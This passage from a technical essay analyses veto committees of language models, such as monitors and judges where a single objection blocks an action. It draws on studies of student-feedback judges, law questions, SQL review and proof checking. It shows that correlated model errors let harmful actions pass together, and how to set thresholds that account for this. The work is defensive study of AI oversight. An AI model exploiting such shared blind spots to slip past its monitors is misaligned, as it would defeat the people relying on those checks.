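| Same company, average accuracy | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Models' errors overlap considerably, even when the models come from different companies, and the overlap increases with accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest caution in explaining this, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. Accurate models may mostly fail on questions that would mislead almost anyone.

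More accurate models make better committee members, even though their errors are more correlated. On HELM, the regressions imply that two average models are both wrong on about 16% of questions, and two of the more accurate models on about 9%. If their errors were independent, the figures would be about 8% and 2%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates how often both models are wrong by a factor of about two for the average pair and four for the more accurate pair. A developer who makes this assumption may become more overconfident as the models improve.

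Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team mixing five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. A veto committee doesn't average its members' answers, so the mixture that works best for averaging may not work best for a veto committee.

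*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also tested the effect of overlap when an applicant needs only one favorable decision. In a simulated job market, 20 language models scored 60 résumés for the same job. Each firm used one model and interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If firms ranked applicants independently at random, the chance that all 20 would reject a given applicant would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. When each firm used a different language model, about 20% of applicants received no interviews.

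In the hiring simulation, an interview corresponds to an objection because one is enough to change the outcome, and rejection by every firm corresponds to no member objecting. The 20 models left out as many applicants as about 5.6 independent firms would. Some of these rejections were probably correct, because not every applicant suited the job. The simulation shows how far 20 models can fall short of 20 independent chances at an interview, but it doesn't measure how many good applicants they all missed. Using models from one company, or only the latest model from each company, left out somewhat more applicants. This increase was small compared with the effect of having every firm use the same model, which would leave out 75% of applicants.

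Forecasts of real events suggest even more overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the three pairs, against a usual range it gives as 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Models from different companies may share well-founded uncertainty as well as bad judgment, and both can raise these correlations. For example, two forecasters who sensibly give every event a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors, because each is 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't.

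### Does a shared developer matter?

Studies disagree about how much more two models share errors when they come from the same developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company, after allowing for accuracy, size and architecture. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. The company effect was only 2.2 points on HELM, and for the résumé scores it was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Kohli's nine-model panel also showed only a slight difference, but *SynthAVE* found a large one.

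Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models' errors on Fermi questions were almost as similar between families as within them. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.833 within families and 0.825 between them (p = 0.36). Models of the same generation were more alike, at 0.871 compared with 0.824 for different generations (p = 0.02), although this was one of many exploratory comparisons. A few questions with extremely large or small answers raised all these correlations, and measures that limit their influence put the overall average between 0.64 and 0.67. They may also have hidden a modest family effect.

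Some of the disagreement probably comes from what "same developer" means in each study. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes many models fine-tuned from an existing one, and these share much of their training with the original. A company's small and large models, or models it released years apart, may have little training in common. Different companies also train on similar public text, which could explain why overlap between their models is high enough to limit any family effect.

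In all of these comparisons, models from different developers still shared many errors. On the Fermi questions, all 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate those above a billion. If committee members had to object whenever a quantity exceeded ten billion, all of them would tend to object too rarely, whichever company had built them.

Developers may be able to predict shared errors better from the models' writing than from which company made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They used a compression program to measure how much two models' texts had in common. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they contain similar sequences. They then corrected for how often each character appeared, so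 that the measure reflected the order of the characters.

Tieman and Markou compared this measure of textual difference with the models' shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance and with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Grouping pairs by similarity of meaning instead made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. The rank correlation between textual difference and shared errors was only −0.216 after they allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. The method could help a developer decide which candidates to test together first, but it is too weak to replace the test.

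## Testing the prediction on panels of language models

A veto panel of similar models should block fewer acceptable actions than a panel of independent models and let more harmful actions through, but most studies of language-model panels are about majority votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, compares the accuracy of juries made from one model with the accuracy predicted by independent errors and by a beta-binomial model. A few recent studies report enough data to work out what would have happened if a single veto could block an action.

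### Fourteen models judging feedback on student programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful counts. The study used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models each wrote feedback on the programs, often as several comments tied to particular lines. All 14 then judged every comment, including their own, as valid or invalid. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's code, a corrected version and the test results.

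Human experts labelled all the comments from six of the 14 models, marking 5,520 as valid and 453 as invalid. An invalid comment gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. If one rejection is enough to withhold a comment from the student, the 14 judges form a veto committee. A false veto is then a rejection of a valid comment, and a miss is an acceptance of an invalid one.

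Most of the 14 judges accepted more than 96% of valid comments but caught less than 25% of invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the smallest share of valid comments (83.8%) and caught the largest share of invalid ones (53.5%).

The 14 judges unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid comments. They unanimously missed 26% of the invalid ones according to the paper's text, or about 29% according to a figure caption. For a rough prediction, suppose the judges' errors are independent and each judge accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones. All 14 would then accept 0.96¹⁴, or 56%, of valid comments and miss 0.75¹⁴, or about 2%, of invalid ones. The last column of the table uses Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates and these rough figures for the other 13 judges.

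| Event | Observed | Independent, equal rates | Independent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 accept a valid comment | 58% | 56% | 49% |
| All 14 accept an invalid comment | 26–29% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

At face value, false vetoes accumulated almost as if the judges were independent, while the judges often missed the same invalid comments. The committee would block 42% of valid comments, close to the 44% that the equal-rate calculation predicts for 14 independent judges, but would let through about 15 times as many invalid comments as predicted.

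The vetoes would block many valid comments because most comments are valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would block about 890 valid comments and about 240 invalid ones. Adding the other 13 judges would block roughly 1,400 more valid comments and 80 to 90 more invalid ones.

### Unequal rates and missing votes

The predicted pass rate for valid comments depends heavily on acceptance rates that are known only approximately. If errors were independent, 49% of valid comments would pass all 14 judges if the 13 other judges each accepted 96% of them, and 64% would pass if each accepted 98%. The observed 58% lies between these figures, so this comparison can't show whether the false vetoes overlapped.

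The result for invalid comments is much more secure. Even if the other 13 judges caught only 10% of invalid comments on average, independence predicts that all 14 would miss just 12%. Their average can't have been much lower than 10%, because at least 71% of invalid comments were caught by one or more judges, 30.9% by four or more, and 2% by all 14. That requires an average of at least 1.8 correct rejections per invalid comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for only about 0.5 of these, which leaves at least about 1.3 for the other 13 judges.

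Missing votes complicate both results. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were unusable at first, often because a judge had misquoted the comment or given the wrong line number. Jain and colleagues matched up many of these automatically, which left 3.5% missing. The 58% and 26% are based on how many judges gave the right label, and a missing vote never counts as right. It therefore counts as a veto when the comment is valid and as no veto when it is invalid. A real committee would have to treat missing votes the same way in both cases.

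If 3.5% of each judge's votes were missing at random, 39% of comments would lack at least one vote. About 96% of valid comments would then have to draw no objection for 58% to receive 14 acceptances. That is impossible if Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejected 16%, because at most 84% could have drawn no objection. The missing votes must have clustered on the same comments or been less common among the labelled comments.

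A committee that ignored missing votes would therefore over-block at a rate between about 16% and 42%. The low end of that range is far below the rate that independence predicts. A committee that treated missing votes as objections would block 42% of valid comments and let through fewer invalid ones. If the missing votes were scattered at random among the invalid comments that no judge caught, this second committee would let through about 16% of invalid comments, compared with less than 1% under independence. The judges therefore shared many misses under either treatment, but the amount of over-blocking remains uncertain. According to AICET's project web page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the data and code are public, so a researcher could replace these ranges with exact counts.

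### What a four-objection rule reveals

Jain and colleagues recommend a rule they call a minority veto, which rejects a comment when at least four of the 14 judges object. It accepted 95.5% of valid comments and rejected 30.9% of invalid ones, compared with 19.2% of invalid ones for a majority vote.

These results also show that the judges shared false vetoes. Four or more judges objected to 4.5% of valid comments. That figure would be only 0.3% if all 14 judges erred independently, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rejecting 16.2% of valid comments and the others rejecting 4% each.

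A beta-binomial model with the same average false-veto rate and an error correlation of 0.1 comes much closer. It predicts that 4.2% of valid comments draw at least four objections and 65% draw none. The observed share with 14 acceptances was only 58%, but missing votes would reduce it. If the average miss rate for invalid comments is 75%, the same kind of model matches a 26% pass-through rate with a correlation of about 0.3. Misses therefore seem more correlated than false vetoes, although the difference is smaller than the first comparison suggested.

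The labels and the prompt may explain some of the overlap. About 900 of the valid comments suggested improvements to code quality or gave explanations that the student didn't need. The prompt asked judges whether a comment accurately addressed a mistake, so several judges could reject such a comment by following the same instruction literally. The prompt also contained one worked example, in which the right verdict was "valid", and this may have encouraged all 14 judges to accept too readily.

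A shared blind spot could explain the 26% of invalid comments that nobody caught. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models this kind of floor for critics from one family. If the judges had such a blind spot and caught the remaining invalid comments independently, at least four would have objected to about 55% of all invalid comments. The actual figure was 30.9%, and the beta-binomial model comes closer, at 40%. The comments outside any blind spot probably varied in difficulty too. With 28 similar judges, the pass-through rate would still be about 26% in the blind-spot model but would fall to about 18% in the beta-binomial model.

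### Why the threshold needed labelled data

Jain and colleagues estimated each writer's precision (the share of its comments that are valid) as the share that the committee accepted. With a threshold of four objections and the repaired votes, the largest error among the six labelled writers was 2.8 percentage points.

The error can be this small because false vetoes and misses cancel. Suppose 93 of a writer's 100 comments are valid. The four-objection rule wrongly rejects about 4.2 of them and wrongly accepts about 4.8 of the 7 invalid ones, so it accepts 93.7 in total, close to the correct 93. If one objection were enough to reject a comment, the estimated share of valid comments would be about 56%.

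Setting the threshold too low makes the estimate too small, and setting it too high makes it too large. No one can tell from the votes alone which threshold makes the errors cancel, because a comment with three objections looks the same whether the objectors are right or wrong. Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to find that a threshold of four worked best, as they acknowledge. They therefore measured the 2.8-point error on data they had used in choosing the rule. A new writer or a different task might need another threshold.

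The cancellation also depends on the mix of comments. Only 86.5% of GPT-4's comments were valid, and at that share the average rates of the four-objection rule would give an estimate more than 5 points too high. The actual error was no more than 2.8 points, so the committee must have performed differently on GPT-4's comments than on the others'. A developer who wants to stop harmful actions can't rely on cancellation, since blocking a good action doesn't undo a harmful one. For that developer, the choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

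### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A panel can nearly always contain a correct member and still make a poor veto committee, as results on a set of law questions show. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without internet access or other tools. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

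All 15 models were right on 95 questions (31.1%) and all 15 were wrong on five (1.6%), so at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the models' errors were independent, multiplying their published accuracy rates would give a 1.1% chance that all 15 are right on a question. Multiplying the corresponding error rates would give a chance of about one in three billion that all 15 are wrong.

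Some of the five shared failures may be due to the questions rather than the models. Manrique and colleagues note that one question depended on a document the models didn't have, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine. On the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to pick a specific answer instead. Even if only these two count, the models failed together far more often than would be expected if their errors were independent.

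Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro answers every question, and each of the other 14 models vetoes any answer that differs from its own.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer | Questions | Nobody objects | Someone objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 276 | 95 | 181 |
| Wrong | 29 | at most 5 | at least 24 |

The 14 reviewers would stop at least 24 wrong answers but also 181 right ones. At least 95% of the answers that got through would be right, up from 90.5% without the committee, but the system would withhold about two-thirds of its answers. If someone knew only that a model had objected to an answer, the answer would still probably be right.

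A correct member helps only if someone can tell its objection from the mistaken ones. A person with a law book could check each disputed answer, but would have to review 205 of the 305 questions. Taking the majority answer instead was right on 84.3% of questions, better than the average model but worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a large group often shared one wrong answer. If a system proposed that answer, no model in that group would object.

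### Vetoes on database queries and proofs

Some studies test committees in which a single objection blocks. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had six openly available models each write one database query for each of 82 requests, for a total of 492. They counted a query as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases. The six models then reviewed the queries, and Ullah and Serwadda evaluated every possible committee of one to six reviewers.

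Some single reviewers accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Ullah and Serwadda scored reviewers and committees by the share of correct queries they accepted minus the share of incorrect ones. The best single reviewers scored just under 0.4, and the best committees of two or three scored only slightly higher. A committee of two independent reviewers who each accepted 98% of correct queries and 60% of incorrect ones would score about 0.6. The small improvement suggests that the reviewers accepted many of the same incorrect queries.

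Committees of four or five accepted few incorrect queries, but they also accepted fewer correct ones. Their rates for incorrect queries may be imprecise, because five of the six models had written correct queries for almost every request, which left few incorrect ones to review. CodeGemma was one of those five, yet it was the worst reviewer. For most of the models that wrote queries, it accepted incorrect queries about as often as correct ones, or more often, so a committee gains little from its vetoes.

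*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) runs one model several times to check a mathematical proof and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it. As in any veto committee, extra runs can only add false vetoes and remove misses, so only the sizes of these changes indicate how much the runs' errors overlap.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured both amounts on 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. GPT-5-mini checked each whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, for up to seven checks in all. Any reported error led to rejection of the proof.

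| GPT-5-mini | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 8.3% | about 34% |
| Up to seven checks | 15.0% | 18.4% |
| Seven independent checks | 45% | 0.05% |

The last row assumes that every check has the same error rates as the first, which isn't quite fair because the later checks examine only part of a proof. About three of the seven checks would cover any particular mistake. But even three independent checks would miss only 4% of flawed proofs, well below the actual 18.4%. In this experiment, the repeated checks avoided most of the over-blocking that independence predicts, but they also lost much of the protection it predicts.

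Some vetoes that were counted as false were correct. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected although human graders had given them full marks. Ten of the proofs had serious errors that the graders had missed, six had minor ones, and the other four rejections made no sense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker model, 18 of 20 rejections made no sense. Uncorrected labels can therefore make a capable committee appear to reject valid proofs more often than it does, and can make correct objections look like shared false vetoes when several members notice the same overlooked error.

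### Comparing shared false vetoes with shared misses

The effective number of members, calculated separately for acceptable and harmful cases, makes these panels comparable. The student feedback results are given as ranges because individual judges' rates are uncertain. The law questions don't separate acceptable from harmful cases, so their row compares how often all the models were right and how often all were wrong.

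| Panel | Members or checks | Effective number, all right | Effective number, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student feedback (Jain and colleagues) | 14 | 11–17 | 4–9 |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Proofs (Huang and colleagues) | up to 7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

In each row, shared errors reduce the effective number more for joint mistakes than for joint correct answers, as they did for Kohli's nine models. This doesn't prove that misses are more correlated than false vetoes, because the earlier beta-binomial example showed the same gap with equal correlations.

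*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers a more direct but very small comparison. It took errors that one automated judge had made with high confidence and counted how often three language models repeated them. On health questions, the judge had wrongly found that a response met a criterion in six cases and wrongly found that a response did not in another six. With three models, each kind of error could be repeated 18 times. The models repeated the first kind 13 times and the second kind 3 times. If meeting the criterion counts as approval, the models shared this judge's misses much more than its false vetoes.

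In a larger sample from a related judge, the language models repeated its confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. But outside the health questions, human raters had been unanimous on only 5 of the 72 cases involved, so many of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to questions on which people disagree.

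## Setting how readily members object and how many objections block

Most of the comparisons so far fixed each member's error rates and varied only how much the errors overlapped. This is unfair to correlated committees, because they block fewer acceptable actions at the same error rates. Their members could object a little more readily, and so catch more harmful actions, before the committee blocked as many acceptable actions as an independent one. A fairer comparison holds B_n equal for the two committees and compares M_n.

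### Two committees with the same over-blocking rate

Suppose each member gives every action a suspicion score and objects if the score is above a threshold t. The usual model from signal-detection theory, which studies how observers tell a signal from noise, assumes that scores follow normal distributions. Let the scores of acceptable actions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let harmful actions score two standard deviations higher on average. Then

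a = 1 − Φ(t),

m = Φ(t − 2),

where Φ(z) is again the chance that a standard normal value falls below z. Lowering t makes a member object more readily, which raises a and lowers m. A single member who vetoes 5% of acceptable actions has a threshold of 1.64 and misses 36.1% of harmful ones.

Ten independent members have to divide the same 5% false-veto rate among them. The Šidák allowance gives each a false-veto rate of 0.51%, which requires a threshold of 2.57. Each member misses 71.5% of harmful actions, but all ten miss the same harmful action only 3.5% of the time.

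The correlated case assumes a correlation r of 0.5 between any two members' scores, close to the average of 0.55 that Turkmen and colleagues estimated for language models. Numerical integration of the one-factor Gaussian model described earlier gives these results.

| Ten members | Threshold | B_10 | M_10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.57 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Correlated, same threshold | 2.57 | 3.7% | 26.4% |
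| Correlated, lower threshold | 2.45 | 5.0% | 21.8% |

Correlation raises the pass-through rate by 22.9 percentage points if the threshold stays the same. Letting the members object more readily recovers 4.6 of those points, or about a fifth. The adjustment is small because the correlated members have room for only 1.3 more points of over-blocking, so each can raise its false-veto rate only from 0.51% to 0.72%.

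The next table gives M_n for committees of other sizes, with B_n always at 5%.

| Members | Independent | Correlated (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 30.1% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 21.8% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.9% |

Ten correlated members protect only slightly better than two independent ones. Adding members can average out the parts of their scores that differ, but not the part they share. With B_n at 5%, even an unlimited number of members, with their scores combined in the best possible way, would let through 11.8% of harmful actions.

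Radio engineers face a similar problem when devices use a channel licensed to someone else. Under one common rule, the devices may transmit only if none of several sensors detects the license holder. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Scheduling Optimization in Multi-Channel Dynamic Spectrum Access Networks* (2014) finds that, for fixed error targets, adding a second sensor reduces listening time more than adding any later one. In *Asymptotic performance of collaborative spectrum sensing under correlated log-normal shadowing*, Ghasemi and Sousa (2007) studied sensors whose reception weakens together because of obstacles. They derived a lower bound on how often such a network misses a chance to use a free channel, which corresponds to a minimum rate of over-blocking.

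### When adjusting the threshold helps more or less

The result that members recover only a fifth of the lost protection depends on a model that assumes normal scores with equal spread, one threshold for everyone, and the same correlation on acceptable and harmful actions. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 on acceptable actions but are independent on harmful ones, ten members with a threshold of 2.45 let through 1.9% of harmful actions, compared with 3.5% for a fully independent committee. If the scores are correlated only on harmful actions, members can't object more readily without blocking more acceptable actions than an independent committee would, so M_10 stays at 26.4%.

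The model also assumes that harmful actions look at least somewhat suspicious on average. If some kind of harmful action gets exactly the same scores as acceptable ones, a committee with B_n at 5% will block only 5% of those harmful actions. Lowering the threshold would block more of them, but it would block acceptable actions just as often.

Finally, the developer needs members that can be adjusted in small steps. A model that answers only "object" or "allow" has no visible threshold to adjust. The developer can ask it for a score or reword its instructions, but rewording may change which actions it objects to as well as how many.

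### Correlated false alarms in clinical trials

Clinical trials provide unusually clear evidence on shared false alarms because statisticians can calculate the correlation between errors from the trial design. When two new treatments are compared with the same control group and the control patients do unusually badly by chance, both treatments look better than they are. The more control patients the comparisons share, the more strongly their errors are correlated.

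Bennett and Mander (2020), in *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, worked through a trial that adds a second treatment after 100 patients have entered each of the first two groups. Each comparison uses 234 control patients, 134 of them shared, so the correlation between the two test statistics is 134/(2 × 234), or 0.286. Each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The last column shows the chance that both tests give a false alarm, which is 5% minus the chance that at least one does.

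| Design | Correlation | At least one false alarm | Two false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trials | 0 | 4.94% | 0.06% |
| Second treatment joins later | 0.286 | 4.77% | 0.23% |
| Both treatments from the start | 0.5 | 4.54% | 0.46% |

Partly sharing the control group lowers the family-wise error rate by only about 3%, but it makes two false alarms almost four times as likely. Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues point out in *The use of complex clinical trials* (2026) that the expected number of false alarms does not change. It is 0.05 in every row, and correlation only means that the false alarms occur in fewer trials.

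Even when two treatments share their whole control group, a false alarm about one raises the chance of a false alarm about the other only from 2.5% to about 18%. Lee, Brown and colleagues (2021) therefore overstate the risk for two treatments when they warn, in *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials*, that if a shared control group causes one false alarm, it is likely to cause others.

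The false-alarm rate allowed for each test also changes little. In Bennett and Mander's calculations, keeping the family-wise error rate at 2.5% requires a critical value of 2.24 for separate trials and 2.21 for trials with a fully shared control group. This raises the false-alarm rate allowed for each test from about 1.26% to 1.35%. A committee with a low limit on over-blocking would gain similarly little from knowing that its members share false vetoes.

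Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues (2020), in *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials*, also calculated how often two tests both miss a real effect. Each test has a 90% chance of detecting an effective treatment, so both miss 1% of the time if they are independent, but 3.2% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. They conclude that Šidák's formula is accurate enough for false alarms if the correlation is below 0.30. That conclusion doesn't apply to misses, because a correlation of 0.29 raises the chance that both tests miss from 1% to 2.1%.

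The two treatments in a trial are separate products, so statisticians disagree about whether to limit the family-wise error rate. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that this should depend on whether the tests support one claim or several, not on whether their errors are correlated. By that standard, a veto committee needs a limit on the error rate of the whole group, because all its members contribute to one decision.

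When a committee loses a member, the remaining members should object more readily, or the committee will protect less than its limit on over-blocking allows. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues describe a similar adjustment in RAMPART, a kidney-cancer trial that allows each of three comparisons a false-alarm rate of 0.97%. If the third treatment is never added, the other two comparisons can each use a rate of 1.5%.

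When false vetoes cluster on the same actions, some are redundant, but the clustering can mislead anyone who reviews blocked actions and counts the objections. Four similar members may object to a chemistry lesson for the same bad reason, and a reviewer who treats their objections as four separate judgments will be too slow to overrule them.

### Setting thresholds from measured overlap

Geneticists often run thousands of related tests, and they have developed methods that use the dependence between tests without assuming a model for it. *Selection in action*, a study of muscle mass in Belgian Blue cattle, shows the basic permutation method. It shuffles the animals' trait values 10,000 times, so that any link between genes and trait is accidental. After each shuffle, it tests every genetic marker and keeps the smallest p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were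 no real effect. A marker passes at the 5% level if its p-value in the unshuffled data is smaller than about 95% of the kept values.

The method works because each animal keeps its own set of genes during the shuffle, so markers that usually occur together still do, and their tests still give false alarms together. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, for very many tests that are dependent only within blocks, no other method of the same single-step type detects more real effects while controlling the family-wise error rate. The proof doesn't cover a committee of ten, but the idea of keeping related results together still applies.

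A developer with labelled acceptable actions can set the threshold directly, without shuffling. Every member scores each action, and the developer converts each member's scores to ranks to put them on the same scale. For each action, the developer records only the highest rank any member gave it, then sets the threshold so that 5% of the actions have a highest rank above it. This accounts for all the overlap, including among three or more members. With 1,000 acceptable actions, the committee's true over-blocking rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%.

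Shuffling each member's scores separately would remove the overlap and show what independent members would do. This comparison is useful, but a threshold set from the shuffled scores would usually be too high for members who share false vetoes, so the committee would miss harmful actions unnecessarily.

A quicker approach replaces the real number of tests with an effective number in Šidák's formula. *Discovering joint associations between disease and gene pairs*, for example, converts the smallest p-value P in a group into 1 − (1 − P)^M_eff, where M_eff is the effective number of tests. For a committee, the same formula gives

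effective number = ln(1 − B_n) / ln(1 − a).

The ten correlated members above each have a false-veto rate of 0.72%, and their B_10 is 5%, so they over-block as often as 7.1 independent members would. They let through as many harmful actions as 3.8 independent members with the same miss rate. The number that geneticists estimate corresponds to 7.1, so a developer who used it to predict M_10 would be far too optimistic.

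*Performance of Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms versus Haplotypes for Genome-Wide Association Analysis* works backwards from permutation results to find the effective number of independent tests. In barley, testing markers one at a time was equivalent to 1,164 independent tests, and one way of grouping neighboring markers reduced this to 521. *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits* instead estimates the number directly from the correlations, counting four correlated blood-fat measurements as 3.41 tests. Accounting for both this correlation and the dependence between genetic variants reduced 262,684 tests to an effective 185,719, which raised the permitted p-value from 1.9 to 2.7 in ten million.

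These estimates use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation in the tests lies along common directions. For the ten members in the example, one formula in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* gives 7.75, which would set B_10 at 4.6%, and a second gives 6, which would set it at 5.8%. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that the second formula agreed well with simulations of genetic tests. In this example it would exceed the committee's limit, so the developer should check the result against actual votes.

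A single effective number may not fit every threshold. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* describes how to check. If the number is constant, the smallest p-values follow a beta distribution whose first parameter is 1, so researchers can test whether the fitted parameter differs from 1. In the Gaussian example, the ten members over-block as often as 7.1 independent members would when each has a false-veto rate of 0.72%, but only as often as 5.8 would when each has a rate of 3.7%.

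### Requiring more than one objection

A committee can also reduce over-blocking by requiring k objections instead of one. If members err independently with equal rates, it blocks an acceptable action with probability

Σ C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j), for j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. It lets a harmful action through if fewer than k members object, with probability

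Σ C(n, j) × (1 − m)^j × m^(n − j), for j from 0 to k − 1.

The next table compares independent errors with the beta-binomial model at a correlation of 0.2, for ten members with a = 5% and m = 20%.

| Objections needed | Acceptable actions blocked: independent | Acceptable actions blocked: ρ = 0.2 | Harmful actions passed: independent | Harmful actions passed: ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1% | 23.9% | 0.00001% | 0.19% |
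| 2 | 8.6% | 12.1% | 0.0004% | 0.80% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 3.7% | 0.09% | 4.5% |

Shared errors reduce over-blocking when one objection is enough to block, but increase it when two are needed, because clustered false vetoes are more likely to reach the required number. When a committee needs several objections, shared errors make it more likely both to block good actions and to let bad ones through. The four-objection rule that Jain and colleagues tested fits this pattern, since it rejected many more valid comments than would be expected if errors were independent.

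*Optimal number of users in Co-operative spectrum sensing in WRAN* (2014) gives a formula for the number of objections that minimizes the sum of the two error rates when members are independent. In the notation used here, it is

k = n / (1 + c), rounded up, with c = ln[a/(1 − m)] / ln[m/(1 − a)].

For the ten members in the table, c is 1.78 and k is 4. A k of 4 also gives the smallest sum in the beta-binomial model, but that sum is about 8.1% instead of 0.19%. The formula treats a blocked good action and a permitted harmful one as equally bad and equally common, so a developer who fears harmful actions more would usually choose a smaller k.

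The comparison changes if every rule must block the same share of acceptable actions. Under a rule that requires more objections to block, each member can object much more readily. The table below uses the same ten members with suspicion scores, with their thresholds set so that the committee blocks 5% of acceptable actions under every rule.

| Objections needed | Each member's false-veto rate: independent | Harmful actions passed: independent | Each member's false-veto rate: r = 0.5 | Harmful actions passed: r = 0.5 |
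|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51% | 3.5% | 0.72% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 0.24% | 2.3% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 22% | 0.02% | 9.1% | 16.1% |

In this model, requiring more objections to block an action improves protection in both columns, but correlated errors remove most of the benefit. Raising the requirement from one objection to five cuts the share of harmful actions that get through by a factor of about 150 when members' errors are independent, but by only about a quarter when they are correlated.

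These figures favor larger values of k because they assume every member is equally able to recognize every harmful action. A single veto is most valuable when one member may notice what the others can't. Suppose ten independent specialists each look for something different, and a harmful action raises only one specialist's score, by four standard deviations. With the thresholds above, a one-objection rule lets 7% of such actions through. A two-objection rule lets through 72% and a five-objection rule 88%, because the specialist needs support from colleagues who see nothing wrong.

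Averaging the members' scores keeps information that counting objections discards. If the ten correlated members block an action whenever their average score exceeds a threshold, again set to block 5% of acceptable actions, they let through 14.6% of harmful ones. That is fewer than under any rule in the table, but averaging also lets nine low scores outweigh one high score.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on language models in *From Debate to Decision*. Three models from different companies debated multiple-choice questions and gave a probability for each possible answer. The system averaged the probabilities and discarded answers whose average fell below a threshold, set using separate questions with known answers. It acted only if exactly one answer remained, and otherwise passed the question to a person.

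On 586 questions, all three models ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer. The system would have sent 81.9% of these to a person, while a rule based on disagreement would have sent none. Simpler thresholds on the averaged probabilities worked about as well. These results suggest that models that all vote the same way can still differ usefully in confidence. The 81.9% doesn't by itself show that the method is worthwhile, because a person would also have to check some correct answers.

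### When to add a member

Suppose a veto committee considers a new member. Let h be the share of harmful actions that every current member misses and the newcomer would catch, and let b be the share of acceptable actions that nobody vetoes and the newcomer would block. If a fraction p of all actions is harmful, the newcomer is worth adding when

p × h × (cost of permitting a harmful action) > (1 − p) × b × (cost of blocking an acceptable one).

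The right-hand side should also include the newcomer's running costs and the delays it causes. The newcomer's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the rule, because catching a harmful action that another member has already caught adds nothing.

In the earlier example with a at 5%, m at 20% and independent errors, the fifth member caught another 0.13% of harmful actions and blocked another 4.1% of acceptable ones. If one action in 100 is harmful, adding that member is worthwhile only if permitting a harmful action is at least 3,150 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.2, the fifth member catches another 0.73% of harmful actions and blocks another 2.1% of acceptable ones, so the threshold falls to about 290 times.

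Shared errors can therefore make a later member more worthwhile, because the first four leave more harm for the fifth to catch. But in the shared-cause model, correlation reduces the fifth member's new catches and new blocks by the same proportion, so the ratio remains 3,150.

The rule can favor a weak candidate. Suppose a committee fails to block 200 of 1,000 harmful actions and blocks 100 of 1,000 acceptable ones, and two candidates vote on the same actions.

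| Candidate | Harmful actions missed when working alone | Harmful actions newly caught | Acceptable actions vetoed when working alone | Acceptable actions newly blocked |
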